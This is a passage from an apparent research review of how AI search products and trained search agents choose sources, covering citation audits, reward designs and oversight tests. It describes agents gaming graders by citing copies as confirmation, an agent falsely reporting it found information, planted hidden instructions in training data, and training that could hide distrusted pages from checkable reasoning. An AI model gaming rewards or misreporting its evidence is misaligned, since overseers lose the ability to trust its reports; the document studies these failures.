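Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI products and to Google and Bing. The AI products averaged 4.3 links per answer, to 3.4 different sites, while the first page of Google and Bing results averaged 10.3 links to 7.3 sites. The AI products varied widely. Gemini cited nothing in 38% of its answers and Grok in 82%.

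These habits can change quickly. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten AI products in March 2026. Grok gave 52 links per question, more than any other product. The questions were different, but a change that large probably reflects a new version or a new way of displaying sources.

AI products also tend to cite different pages from those that ordinary search lists. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries in September 2025. On average, 53% of the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above its ordinary results) were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

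Even search systems from the same company return mostly different sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini 2.5 Flash model in December 2025. Each returned about nine sources per query. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews. For two lists of nine sources, a similarity of 0.18 means they share about three pages.

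Some disagreement between systems is expected, because even a single system can cite different sources when a query is repeated. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found that the two sets of pages from AI Overviews were 18% similar, compared with 45% for ordinary search. But Grossman and colleagues found that Google's systems differed from each other much more than the same system differed between two runs.

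The evidence is uneven for the common claim that AI products cite less popular sites than ordinary search does. Kirsten and colleagues report that 38% of the sites in ordinary Google results were among the 1,000 most visited on the web, only slightly more than the 34% for AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues report that every AI product except ChatGPT cited less popular sites than ordinary search did, but this is clear in their figures only for Copilot and Gemini, whose typical sites ranked around 3,900th and 3,800th in popularity. The typical site ranked 746th for Google and 2,412th for Bing, and most other AI products fell between or close to those ranks.

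A different set of sites doesn't necessarily give the reader more information. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main ideas across all the systems' responses to each query. The AI systems covered 71% to 78% of these ideas on average, and Google's top ten results covered 78%. The first five Google results usually had high coverage on their own.

Ordinary search results were better at showing disagreement. For questions that could be answered "yes", "no" or "it depends", all ten Google results gave the same kind of answer only 16% of the time. An AI product has to turn that disagreement into one response. When the researchers asked again five minutes later, with the models' randomness set to its minimum where possible, between 9% and 27% of answers changed, for example from "yes" to "no".

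### Broader in some studies, narrower in others

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI products spread their citations more widely than ordinary search engines, because all six had a lower Gini index than Google or Bing. However, only Gemini and Grok, which cited the fewest sources, had a clearly lower index than both search engines. The researchers suspect that having few citations partly explains the result. A product that rarely cites anything has little chance to cite the same site twice, so its citations look evenly spread.

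They also found that 37% of all the sites in their data appeared only in AI answers. But they compared six AI products with two search engines, and the six together would probably turn up more unusual sites even if each one were no more varied than Google.

In *Synthetic Sources?* (May 2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search products. They found that the citations were considerably concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.68 for all four products together. They also used a detector to estimate how many of the cited pages were written by AI.

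| Product | Sources per answer | Gini index | AI-generated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 0.648 | 7.3% |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 0.492 | 27.8% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 0.563 | 9.4% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 0.595 | 14.7% |

ChatGPT cited the most sources per answer, but its citations were also the most concentrated among a few sites. Product A shows the same pattern more strongly. Across the four products, the 25 most cited sites accounted for 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of sites appeared only once. The same data can therefore be used to show either reliance on a few sites or a very wide range of sources.

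The concentration of citations also differs greatly between products. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the 20 most cited sites received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the AI product of the Chinese search company Baidu. The average similarity between two products' lists of most cited sites was 0.2, but Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten.

Products can favour the same sites overall and still cite different pages for the same question. *Scoring With the Engine*, by a company that monitors AI citations, compared the pages that four products cited for the same prompts. In 85% of pairwise comparisons, the two products cited no page in common. The study used only 15 prompts, all about marketing software, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

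For news, language models tend to draw on a narrower range of outlets than search engines do, though not in every case. In a study that appeared in November 2026, Kerche and colleagues asked three search engines and four language models about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries. The events dated from spring 2025, and the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For English questions about events in a single country, all four models had a lower effective number of outlets than the search engines. For questions in the local language, the number was again lower for GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity, but it was higher for Grok, and Claude's results were mixed.

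Part of the difference between languages comes from the search engines. Across all nine countries, Google's effective number of outlets was 124 for people searching in English from the United States and 76.5 for people searching in their own language from their home country. The models' numbers varied less between languages, so they compared worse with the search engines in English, where the search engines' numbers were highest.

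The results for local news are more consistent, with all four AI systems citing a smaller share of local outlets than search engines did. For people searching at home in their own language, 41.3% of the news outlets in search engine results came from the country where the event took place. The share was 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 11.6 points lower for Perplexity, with the other two in between. This matters for reliability because a local paper may have had a reporter at the event, while a foreign outlet may be repeating an agency story.

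The studies also count different things. Zhang and colleagues counted links to every kind of site, but only links shown to users. Kerche and colleagues counted only news outlets, but included pages that a model retrieved without citing. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, for which only citations are available. There may be no general answer to whether AI search draws on a broader range of sources than ordinary search.

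### More variety doesn't mean better sources

The AI-generated pages in *Synthetic Sources?* came almost entirely from rarely cited sites. The 25 most cited sites received nearly a quarter of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Government sites, Wikipedia and scientific publishers were prominent among those 25. Of the four products, Copilot spread its citations most evenly and had by far the highest share of AI-generated sources. Four products are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show why a developer shouldn't simply reward an agent for citing more sites.

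About 16% of the sources that Allaham and Diakopoulos could read were AI-generated. The true share may be higher, because their detector did not flag 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text, though people may have written some of those articles. AI-written pages can be accurate, so the 16% figure is not an error rate, but it suggests that agents often cite pages that nobody with first-hand knowledge wrote.

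Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, tried to measure quality directly. In February 2026 they published scores for 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 queries. A language model rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, clear ownership, a named and qualified author, the site's authority, and a clear layout. The overall score counts each content measure one and a half times and converts the total to a scale with a maximum of 100. Here are some of the results:

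| System | Relevance | Site authority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee (AI search tool) | 4.44 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 81.3 |
| Google Search, top five results | 3.95 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.63 | 3.99 | 79.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.18 | 78.5 |
| Tavily (AI search tool) | 3.55 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

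GPT-5 scored clearly higher than the other systems, which were close together. Google's ordinary search results beat five of those other systems. GPT-5's lead came from the authority, accuracy and neutrality of its sources, though they were slightly less relevant than Google's.

Jin and colleagues argue that the best sources lie outside ordinary search results. Their evidence is that GPT-5's sources overlapped least with Google's results, while those of Tavily, the lowest-scoring system, overlapped most. The systems in between fit this pattern less well. Gemini 3 Pro ranked eighth, even though only 21% of its sources appeared in the first five pages of Google results.

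The scores partly measure how trustworthy a page looks. A page can earn points for naming its author and keeping advertisements unobtrusive, and the top mark for accuracy goes to pages that cite primary sources, even if nobody has checked what those sources say. The researchers tuned the rating model on just 45 pages that people had scored. It differed from the human scores by about half a point on most measures and by 0.91 on freshness, which is more than the gap between most of the systems. Averaging over hundreds of pages would remove random errors but not a consistent bias towards polished pages. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes Gensee.

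A second audit, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), covered subjects on which unreliable sites are common. The researchers asked four assistants about each of 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, sometimes as a user who wanted to check the claim and sometimes as one who believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores news outlets for accuracy, and excluded unrated sites. The table gives the share of rated citations that went to non-credible sites.

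| Topic | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Climate change | 3.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Local issues | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Health | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| US politics | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The war in Ukraine and climate change had the highest rates for every assistant except Qwen Chat, which did worst on local issues. The assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times when answering questions about the war, and roughly three quarters of these citations went to sites linked to Russian propaganda.

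The rates are low, but an unreliable site has more chances to appear in a long list of sources. GPT-5 cited 20 sources per chat, and 15% of its chats included a disinformation site. Perplexity cited six, and 3.5% of its chats included one. Citing such a site can be legitimate, since an assistant may link to it to show where a false claim began. When Vykopal and colleagues checked the factual statements in the answers, non-credible sites supported only 1.4% of GPT-5's and 0.1% of Perplexity's.

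GPT-4o gave slightly more non-credible sources to users who said they believed the false claim (2.7%) than to users who wanted to check it (1.8%). The difference could be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the effect of a wrong suggestion on some of the agents in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

The two audits rank the same companies' products very differently. In *SourceBench*, GPT-5 came first and Perplexity came tenth of 12, but in the second audit GPT-5 had the lowest share of credible citations (71.4%) and Perplexity had the highest (86.3%). *SourceBench* rated individual pages cited for ordinary questions, whereas the second audit rated whole sites cited for disputed claims. GPT-5 may also have operated differently in the two audits. In the second, it automatically used longer reasoning in only 10% of chats, and 85.8% of its rated citations in those chats were credible, compared with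 69.8% in the rest. Longer reasoning may have helped it select better sources, or it may have used longer reasoning when good sources were easier to find.

Two studies of AI Overviews also disagree. Grossman and colleagues found that generative search relied on less credible sources than ordinary search for politically sensitive and other high-stakes questions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that the cited sites were more credible than the ordinary results on the same page. Both findings could be right because the studies covered different questions at different times.

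### What these audits can't tell us about training

A product can cite a page only if its search tool finds it. *Scoring With the Engine* writes this as

P(page is cited) = P(page reaches the model) · P(model cites it, given that it does)

Suppose one product's search tool returns the official engineer's report for 20% of questions about bridges, and the model cites it 90% of the time when it appears. Another product's tool returns the report for 90% of questions, but the model cites it only 20% of the time when it appears. Both products cite the report in 18% of answers, so an audit of citations would show no difference, although the first model is far more likely to cite an official report that its search returns.

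Jin and colleagues tested two versions of a DeepSeek model, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't, with two search tools, Tavily and Gensee. Switching the non-reasoning version from Tavily to Gensee raised the source score by about six points. Keeping Tavily and switching to the reasoning version raised it by about the same amount. Making both changes helped less than making either one alone. A developer could therefore get better sources by changing the search tool or the model, without further training.

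AI search products may also favour sites owned by their parent companies. Liu and colleagues found that 24.4% of citations in Baidu's Wenxin went to Baidu's own sites, almost 14 times those sites' share in other products. ByteDance's Doubao favoured ByteDance's sites to a similar degree. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI systems cited Google's own sites more often than its ordinary search did. They also found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite sites that block Google's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for its AI systems, even though AI Overviews can still use those sites' content. Licensing deals with publishers could have similar effects, but none of these audits measured those effects.

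Products also differ in their instructions. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. OpenAI's o4-mini searched the web for 634 of them when given its own instructions and for 478 when given GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140. Instructions therefore explain some of the difference, and the models themselves explain more. But the experiment tested when models search, not which sites they cite, and the models differ in more than their rewards.

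No published study appears to have compared the sites that one model cites before and after reinforcement learning, which would be the direct test of how training affects its sources. The closest comparisons count pages or searches instead. In *Chaining the Evidence*, outcome training slightly reduced the number of pages cited, but the researchers didn't report which sites they came from. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* compared a 3-billion-parameter agent with its untrained base model on 51,713 questions. GRPO with an outcome reward raised the average number of searches from 2.28 to 3.00, the maximum allowed, and the rate of repeated queries from 23.9% to 42.4%. Repeating a query usually returns the same pages, so an agent can learn to search more without seeing many more sources.

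A developer with copies of a model saved before and after training could run the missing comparison of their citations fairly cheaply. Both copies would need the same live search engine, instructions and citation rules, and the developer would have to record every page the search returned and every page each copy cited. Training can change the queries an agent writes, and therefore the pages it sees. Giving both copies identical search results would remove that difference and show whether training had changed which of those pages they open and cite.

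## Can the reward be changed so that the choice of source counts?

Developers who train their own agents can make the reward depend on which sources the agents use, in addition to auditing those sources. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and most of the agents improved on the measures their designers chose. But few of these rewards depend on who published a page, and it is less clear whether the agents also improved on measures that the reward didn't include.

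The most thorough effort to reward the choice of source is *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, which Zhao, Hao and colleagues at Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University published in October 2026. It starts from four attempts at one question, all of which end with the answer "1945". In attempt A, the agent cites two pages with separate evidence roots. In B, it cites three pages that share a root. In C, it retrieves but ignores a page that contradicts the answer. In D, it cites a contradicting page as support. An outcome reward gives all four a score of 1, so the agent would learn nothing from their differences.

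### Six layers of checks

Zhao, Hao and colleagues replace the single score with a decision tree. A grader receives the question, the retrieved pages and the answer with its citations. It works through up to six layers in order and stops at the first failure. The answer's label is the number of the layer it failed, or 7 if it passed them all, and the reward is

(label − 1) / 6

The researchers also used the tree to audit 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All 256 had already passed the service's own correctness check.

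| Layer | What the answer must do | Reward for failing here | Yuanbao answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a relevant page for its main claim | 0 | 23 |
| 2 | Cite at least two pages that support the claim | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | Cite pages with at least two separate evidence roots | 0.33 | 85 |
| 4 | Acknowledge any serious conflict among the retrieved pages | 0.50 | 32 |
| 5 | If the pages agree, report them without overstating or understating; if they conflict, say which page takes which side | 0.67 | 25 |
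| 6 | If the pages conflict, weigh their authority, date and consistency | 0.83 | 2 |
| – | Pass every layer | 1 | 85 |

Attempt A could pass every layer, while B would fail at the third and C at the fourth. D would fail at the second layer if the misused page left it with only one real source, and at a later layer otherwise.

A third of Yuanbao's right answers therefore presented a single source as if it were several. The agent also ignored a conflict more often than it acknowledged one. Only 5 of the 85 answers that passed every layer involved a conflict, so we can learn little from the audit about how well the agent settles disagreements. The answers came from reinforcement learning logs, and an outcome reward would have given them full marks. But the researchers didn't audit an earlier version of the agent, so we can't tell whether training caused these faults. The data are mostly Chinese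 and come from one service.

A publisher's authority matters only at the sixth layer, where the grader's instructions rank official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company statements and personal blogs. The instructions also allow an answer saying that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter. When the sources agree, their publishers don't affect the reward, so an agent that relies on two bloggers with separate evidence can earn the full reward.

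The order of the layers can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. In the bridge example, only the engineer's report gives 1933. An answer that relies on the report and explains why the other pages are wrong has only one supporting source, so under the written criteria it fails at the second layer and earns 0.17. An answer of "1932" that cites three copies of the travel site reaches the third layer and earns 0.33.

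### Training a grader and then an agent

Natural answers rarely fail at the later layers, so they give a grader few examples to learn from there. The researchers therefore built examples from real questions and retrieved pages, adding pages where necessary and rewriting the answers to fail at a chosen layer. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of web clutter found 90.5% of the added pages with no false alarms, so a grader could have learned to recognise those pages instead of judging evidence. After the researchers matched the style of the added pages to that of the retrieved pages, the rule found none.

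They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader. Training raised its exact-label accuracy from 38.3% to 83.9% on 1,160 test examples that language models and human experts had vetted. Only one of the 22 untrained set-ups they tested did better, and it used a model 80 times larger. Accuracy may be lower on ordinary answers, because the vetting removed cases where the experts disagreed with the models' verdicts.

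Next, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with a reward that depended only on the grader's label, not on whether the answer was right. The queries and retrieved pages stayed fixed, and the model wrote only the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the answers the model gave to 512 questions before and after training.

| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
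| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |
| Mean | 2.83 | 4.19 |

Much of this gain came from the model learning to cite at all. Among answers that passed the first layer, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. Among answers that cited at least two supporting pages, the share with separate evidence roots rose from 57% to 65%. These groups contain different questions before and after training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the model got somewhat better at citing independent sources.

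The researchers describe a check that could reveal gaming. If all the supporting pages for a question trace back to one root, no truthful answer can score above 3, a limit they call the honest ceiling. A higher score would mean that the judge had made a mistake or that the model had learned to pass off copies as confirmation. The paper doesn't report a result for this check. After training, 316 of the 512 answers scored 4 or more, so if more than 196 questions had only one root available, some of those scores must have been too high. To settle this, the researchers would need to publish the number of such questions and their scores.

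The retrieved pages stayed fixed, so the experiment also can't show whether this reward would change what an agent searches for or opens. The researchers claim that the reward improved the use of evidence, not that it improved accuracy.

### Paying for the evidence behind a right answer

The six-layer reward can pay in full for a wrong answer if two independent sources make the same mistake. Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), the method that Zhang, Lv and colleagues propose in *Chaining the Evidence*, pays for evidence only when the answer is right. It breaks each question into separate facts. A fact counts if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of supported facts connects it to the answer. The reward is

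R = O · (0.7 + 0.3 · r / r_max)

where O is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r is the share of facts that count, and r_max is the highest share in the group. A right answer with half as many connected facts as the best attempt earns 0.85. Suppose all four attempts in a group are right, two with full evidence and two with half as much. CaRR's rewards of 1, 1, 0.85 and 0.85 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

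Outcome training had made the researchers' 30-billion-parameter agent less thorough, but CaRR made it more thorough. With CaRR, it cited 4.3 pages per question and connected 5.2 facts to the answer, compared with 3.5 pages and 4.0 facts after outcome training. When the researchers doubled the length limit used in training, the CaRR-trained agent scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, compared with 18.9% after outcome training.

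Two restrictions turned out to be important. These are results for the 4-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp, also at the doubled limit:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 14.7% |
| Full CaRR | 17.5% |
| CaRR without the requirement that facts connect to the answer | 15.1% |
| CaRR with evidence payments for wrong answers too | 13.3% |

Without the connection requirement, the agent learned to find people and things that fitted isolated facts but were unrelated to its answer. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't earn more by citing huge numbers of them. They checked the grader against human judgement on 164 facts and found it 95.1% accurate, though the facts came from only ten attempts.

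CaRR ignores who published a page, so ten content farms could bring as much reward as ten official records. It also needs questions that break down into definite facts. For open-ended reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) follows Shao and colleagues' *DR Tulu* in combining several rewards. It weights the rubric score at 0.5, format at 0.2, citation quality at 0.2 and searching at 0.1.

### Paying the agent to respond to evidence

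A page can support an answer without having influenced it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness gate in *MedAgent-R1* can ensure that the evidence supports the answer, but not that it influenced the answer. SOAR, by Huang and colleagues, rewards an agent only for matching its answer to the source it declares. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewards influence more directly, by altering the evidence and measuring how the agent reacts.

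After each search, their agent must state whether the results are helpful and cite the ones it used. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The training program replaces the cited text with unrelated text and measures the probability again. If it falls to 0.3, the agent earns 0.6, and if it stays at 0.9, the agent earns nothing. When the agent's verdict is "no", the program inserts a passage that a language model has written to sound relevant, and the agent earns the increase in its probability of "yes". For a correctly formatted attempt, the whole reward is

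R = (valid citations + sensitivity to evidence + answer score) / 3

Early in training, the answer score mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, it increasingly measures whether the answer is right.

The inserted passage doesn't have to be true, so an agent could learn to judge any relevant-sounding text helpful. That habit is dangerous when the agent meets a false page like those in *DRNOISE*. The test also covers only how the agent judges the search results, so an agent could judge relevance well and still answer from memory.

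Ma and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter agent with a version of DeepResearcher that they retrained with the same tools and a reward for format and correctness. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, their agent's accuracy averaged 7.2 points higher across seven test sets. But GPT-4o-mini had also been a judge during training, and the gain was 4.6 points when measured by word overlap with the gold answers. Their agent was also trained on demonstrations from GPT-5, which may account for part of the difference.

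The retrained DeepResearcher offers some evidence about how outcome reward affects where an agent looks. Its mix of tools narrowed during training, and by the end 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page, so it relied mostly on titles and snippets. In one example, the researchers replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent noted that it had found nothing relevant. The researchers report that this contrast was consistent but don't give a count.

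In July 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct lesson in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*. Each training question came with search results that mixed good evidence with planted material, such as false summaries, outdated facts and hidden instructions. The reward, before a deduction for long responses, was

| What the agent does | Reward |
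|---|---|
| Gives a complete, correct answer and adopts nothing planted | +1 |
| Gives a wrong or incomplete answer but adopts nothing planted | 0 |
| Adopts planted material or fails to search | −1 |

The results were weak. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model met the standard for +1 on 22.5% of 325 test questions before training, 25.5% after training with a string-matching grader, and 26.5% after training with a language model as grader. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

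The test set was also faulty because the program that built it had sometimes replaced good evidence with a sentence that didn't support the answer. The researchers discovered this after training and corrected the evidence for 233 of the 325 questions, but didn't change the training data. All the figures above come from the corrected test set.

The definition of "adopting" planted material may be a bigger problem. Before training, the model answered 276 questions correctly, but 203 of those answers failed because a planted phrase appeared in the response or its reasoning. A mention counts as a rejection only if a word such as "false" or "not" appears close to the phrase, so a model that carefully discussed a false claim before rejecting it could fail. Training with this rule might teach an agent to stop mentioning the pages it distrusts, which would make its reasoning harder to check.

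The model also trained without demonstrations. In *EchoSpec*, a reward for resisting false pages likewise had little effect until the agent had seen examples of how to resist them.

### Paying for individual searches

With an outcome reward, GRPO penalises even useful searches when the attempt ends in a wrong answer. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, correct this by giving credit to each query. They built 14,000 questions and marked the Wikipedia passages that establish each step towards the answer. Coverage is

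steps whose supporting passages the agent has retrieved / all steps

A search earns credit for raising coverage above its previous maximum, so repeating a successful search earns nothing. The method compares this credit with that of the same-numbered search in other attempts at the question. Leaving out an adjustment for length, it then sets

advantage of the query's tokens = outcome advantage + 0.5 · relative credit for the search

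A query that finds good evidence can therefore gain probability even if the final answer is wrong. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and measured its word overlap with the gold answers over seven test sets:

| Reward | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 51.3% |
| Coverage added to the score for the whole attempt | 52.6% |
| Credit given to individual queries | 54.3% |
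| The same credit shuffled among attempts | 52.2% |

The gain was therefore larger when the credit went to the right search. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. At the same level of coverage, however, the new agent's answers weren't consistently better, so it had learned to find more evidence but showed little sign of using it better.

Coverage counts only the marked passages, so an agent gets no credit for finding an equally good source elsewhere. A developer could reward authority by marking only official records, but someone would have to choose them. Another version needs no marked passages and gives credit when retrieved text contains the gold answer. It reached 53.5%, but a page from a content farm can meet that condition as easily as an official record. *STAMP* (2026) gives credit to the search or page-reading step that first revealed evidence the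 final answer cites.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, reward the form of the query instead. Their agent, WebFilter, searches Google and can use operators such as "site:", which limits results to one website, and "after:", which limits them to recent pages. The reward is

0.4 · correct answer + 0.2 · operators helped + 0.4 · F1

A language model scores the first two terms. If the total is zero, the agent still gets a reward of 0.1 if it used any operator. When every attempt in a group totals zero and only one used an operator, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this 0.1 count as much as a single right answer would have. Over 75% of queries contained operators with this reward, compared with under 10% without it.

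The agent gets the same 0.1 reward whichever website it limits a search to, whether a content farm or a government site. Its instructions name some trusted domains, including Wikipedia and Chinese government sites, and in one example it restricts a question about film release dates to IMDb. But the researchers don't report how often it chose each site. Average accuracy over six test sets was 64.1% with both rewards for operators and 59.4% without them. The gold answers for most of those questions come from Wikipedia, so searching Wikipedia directly would raise the score even if the agent hadn't learned to recognise a good source.

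The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it pays for | Labels needed | Does site authority count? | How an agent could game it | Live web? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer tree | Independent sources and honest handling of conflict | Examples of each kind of failure, to train the grader | Only when sources conflict | Add copies of a source | No, fixed web pages |
| CaRR | Cited facts that connect to a right answer | Gold answers and the facts in each question | No | Cite many pages, up to the cap | Yes |
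| Proof-of-Use | Changing its verdict when the evidence changes | Gold answers | No | React to anything that sounds relevant | Yes, with other tools |
| Selective adoption | Right answers that avoid planted material | Gold answers and lists of planted phrases | No | Avoid mentioning bad pages | No, fixed text |
| Retrieval credit | Searches that find marked passages | Gold answers and marked passages | Only if the marking favours it | Retrieve the passages and ignore them | No, a copy of Wikipedia |
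| WebFilter | Search operators | Gold answers | Only in the instructions | Add any operator to a query | Yes |

### Does a source reward only move the target?

Under any of these designs, an agent may learn whatever the new grader accepts as good sourcing, just as it previously learned whatever produced the gold answer. Rubric training outside search shows that this can happen. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on rubrics for medical consultations. Its rubric score rose, and its answers became four times as long. But when two judges compared answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of cases and the other in nearly all. Both judges did prefer the trained model's answers in dialogue and writing. A judge from the same family as the training grader found a smaller loss on the medical task, so a developer who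 relies on a similar judge may underestimate the problem.

This affects how much weight to give the rise from 2.83 to 4.19 under the six-layer tree. Gemini was not the training grader, so the rise probably isn't due only to the smaller grader's mistakes. But Gemini followed the same six-layer instructions, and would also prefer three copies of the travel site to the engineer's report alone. Mahmoud and colleagues found with other rubrics that a judge can't make up for faults the rubric leaves out, even if it applies the rubric correctly. A fairer test would be to ask people, or a judge without the tree, which answers had better sources.

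The evidence for CaRR is stronger, because its agents improved on things the reward didn't measure. GPT-5-Chat, which had no part in the training, judged their accuracy on separate test questions. The 30-billion-parameter agent also scored 42.0 on writing long reports, a task it hadn't trained on, compared with 39.3 after outcome training. In *MedAgent-R1*, physicians confirmed that the gated reward had reduced unsupported claims. So the objection doesn't always hold. But none of these checks measured whether the agents had chosen more trustworthy websites.

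CaRR rewards an agent only when its answer is right, which seems to prevent some gaming, but an agent that trusted the engineer's report would get no reward if the gold answer were the mistaken 1932. The six-layer tree doesn't use a gold answer, but it would penalise the same agent for having only one supporting source. *EchoSpec* can reward an agent for trusting one passage over eight echoes because it specifies in advance which passage is the primary evidence.

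## How can people oversee which sources an agent relies on?

People can notice that an agent uses poor sources even when no reward or test checks them. Anthropic described such a case in a June 2025 article about Claude's Research feature, which divides a question among several agents. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Human testers found that early agents consistently chose content farms over "authoritative but less highly-ranked sources", such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts, which helped.

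Training may not have caused this habit. The better sources ranked lower in the search results, so an agent that opened only the top results would have behaved the same way. A prompt does not change what the model learned in training, so a developer would need to repeat the check after changing the prompt or the model.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) recommends checking that a research agent's sources are authoritative, "rather than simply the first retrieved". It also advises developers to grade what an agent produces, not the path it took, because agents often find good approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. Grading the answer alone isn't enough to judge source choice, but a developer can record which pages the agent relied on without requiring it to find them in a set order.

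### What the final citations leave out

Someone who sees only the final citations can't tell what the agent searched for, which results it passed over or when it stopped. In the bridge example, a reader would need the full log to see that the agent took the year from a travel site and not from the encyclopedia it cited.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared logs with citations for about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models typically visited ten relevant sites and cited five. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. The logs may also be incomplete, since about 7% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-4o search models didn't appear in them, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs before sharing them. These products have changed since, but an outside auditor still depends on what the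 developer chooses to record. Strauss and colleagues want every provider to supply a standard record of each query, retrieval and citation, which existing monitoring software could produce.

Accurate citations can also come from a one-sided search. Suppose ten studies address a question, five on each side, and the agent reads four supporting studies and one opposing study. Scored from −1 to 1, the studies it read average 0.6, while all ten average zero. Xiao and colleagues propose a way to estimate the average for the whole pool from the agent's log. Before some adjustments for short searches, it is

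average predicted score of all N studies + (1/K) · Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N · p · s)

The sum covers the studies the agent read, and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For each study, p is the probability that the agent would choose it, and s is the probability that the search would last long enough to reach it. A study the agent was unlikely to reach therefore counts for more. In tests with a public research agent, the adjusted method's estimates were 60% closer to the pool's true average than a simple average of what the agent had read. On medical reviews, they were only 9% closer.

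The method needs a known pool of documents and a log of the agent's probabilities, which few products would have. It also can't measure how training changed the search. If the documents an agent reads average 0.1 before training and 0.5 after, a perfect correction gives the same pool average both times. To find the effect of training, an overseer has to compare what the agent read before and after training.

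### Paired tests before release

A paired test gives an agent the same question twice and changes one thing about the pages it can find.

| Change | What a careful agent does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Add a page with a false answer | Checks the records and keeps the right answer | Adopts the false answer |
| Add reworded copies of one page | Treats them as one source | Cites them as confirmation |
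| Delete the page that establishes the answer | Finds other good evidence or abstains | Gives the same answer with a weaker citation |

*DRNOISE* uses the first kind of change, and *EchoSpec* uses all three. Deletion is the hardest to carry out because the agent may find the missing page elsewhere. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that laboratories can run themselves, reports a test of 50 questions that each depended on a single paper. The test removed those papers from the assistant's collection and cut off its outside connections so that it couldn't fetch them from online databases.

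The results of deletion can also be hard to interpret. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, gave Claude Opus 5 files of evidence about drug programmes and asked whether each programme had advanced beyond mid-stage trials. Removing the evidence raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.6%. The model could still see the names of the gene and the disease, and may have remembered the outcome. Deletion also made the prompt shorter and changed its format, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of the evidence.

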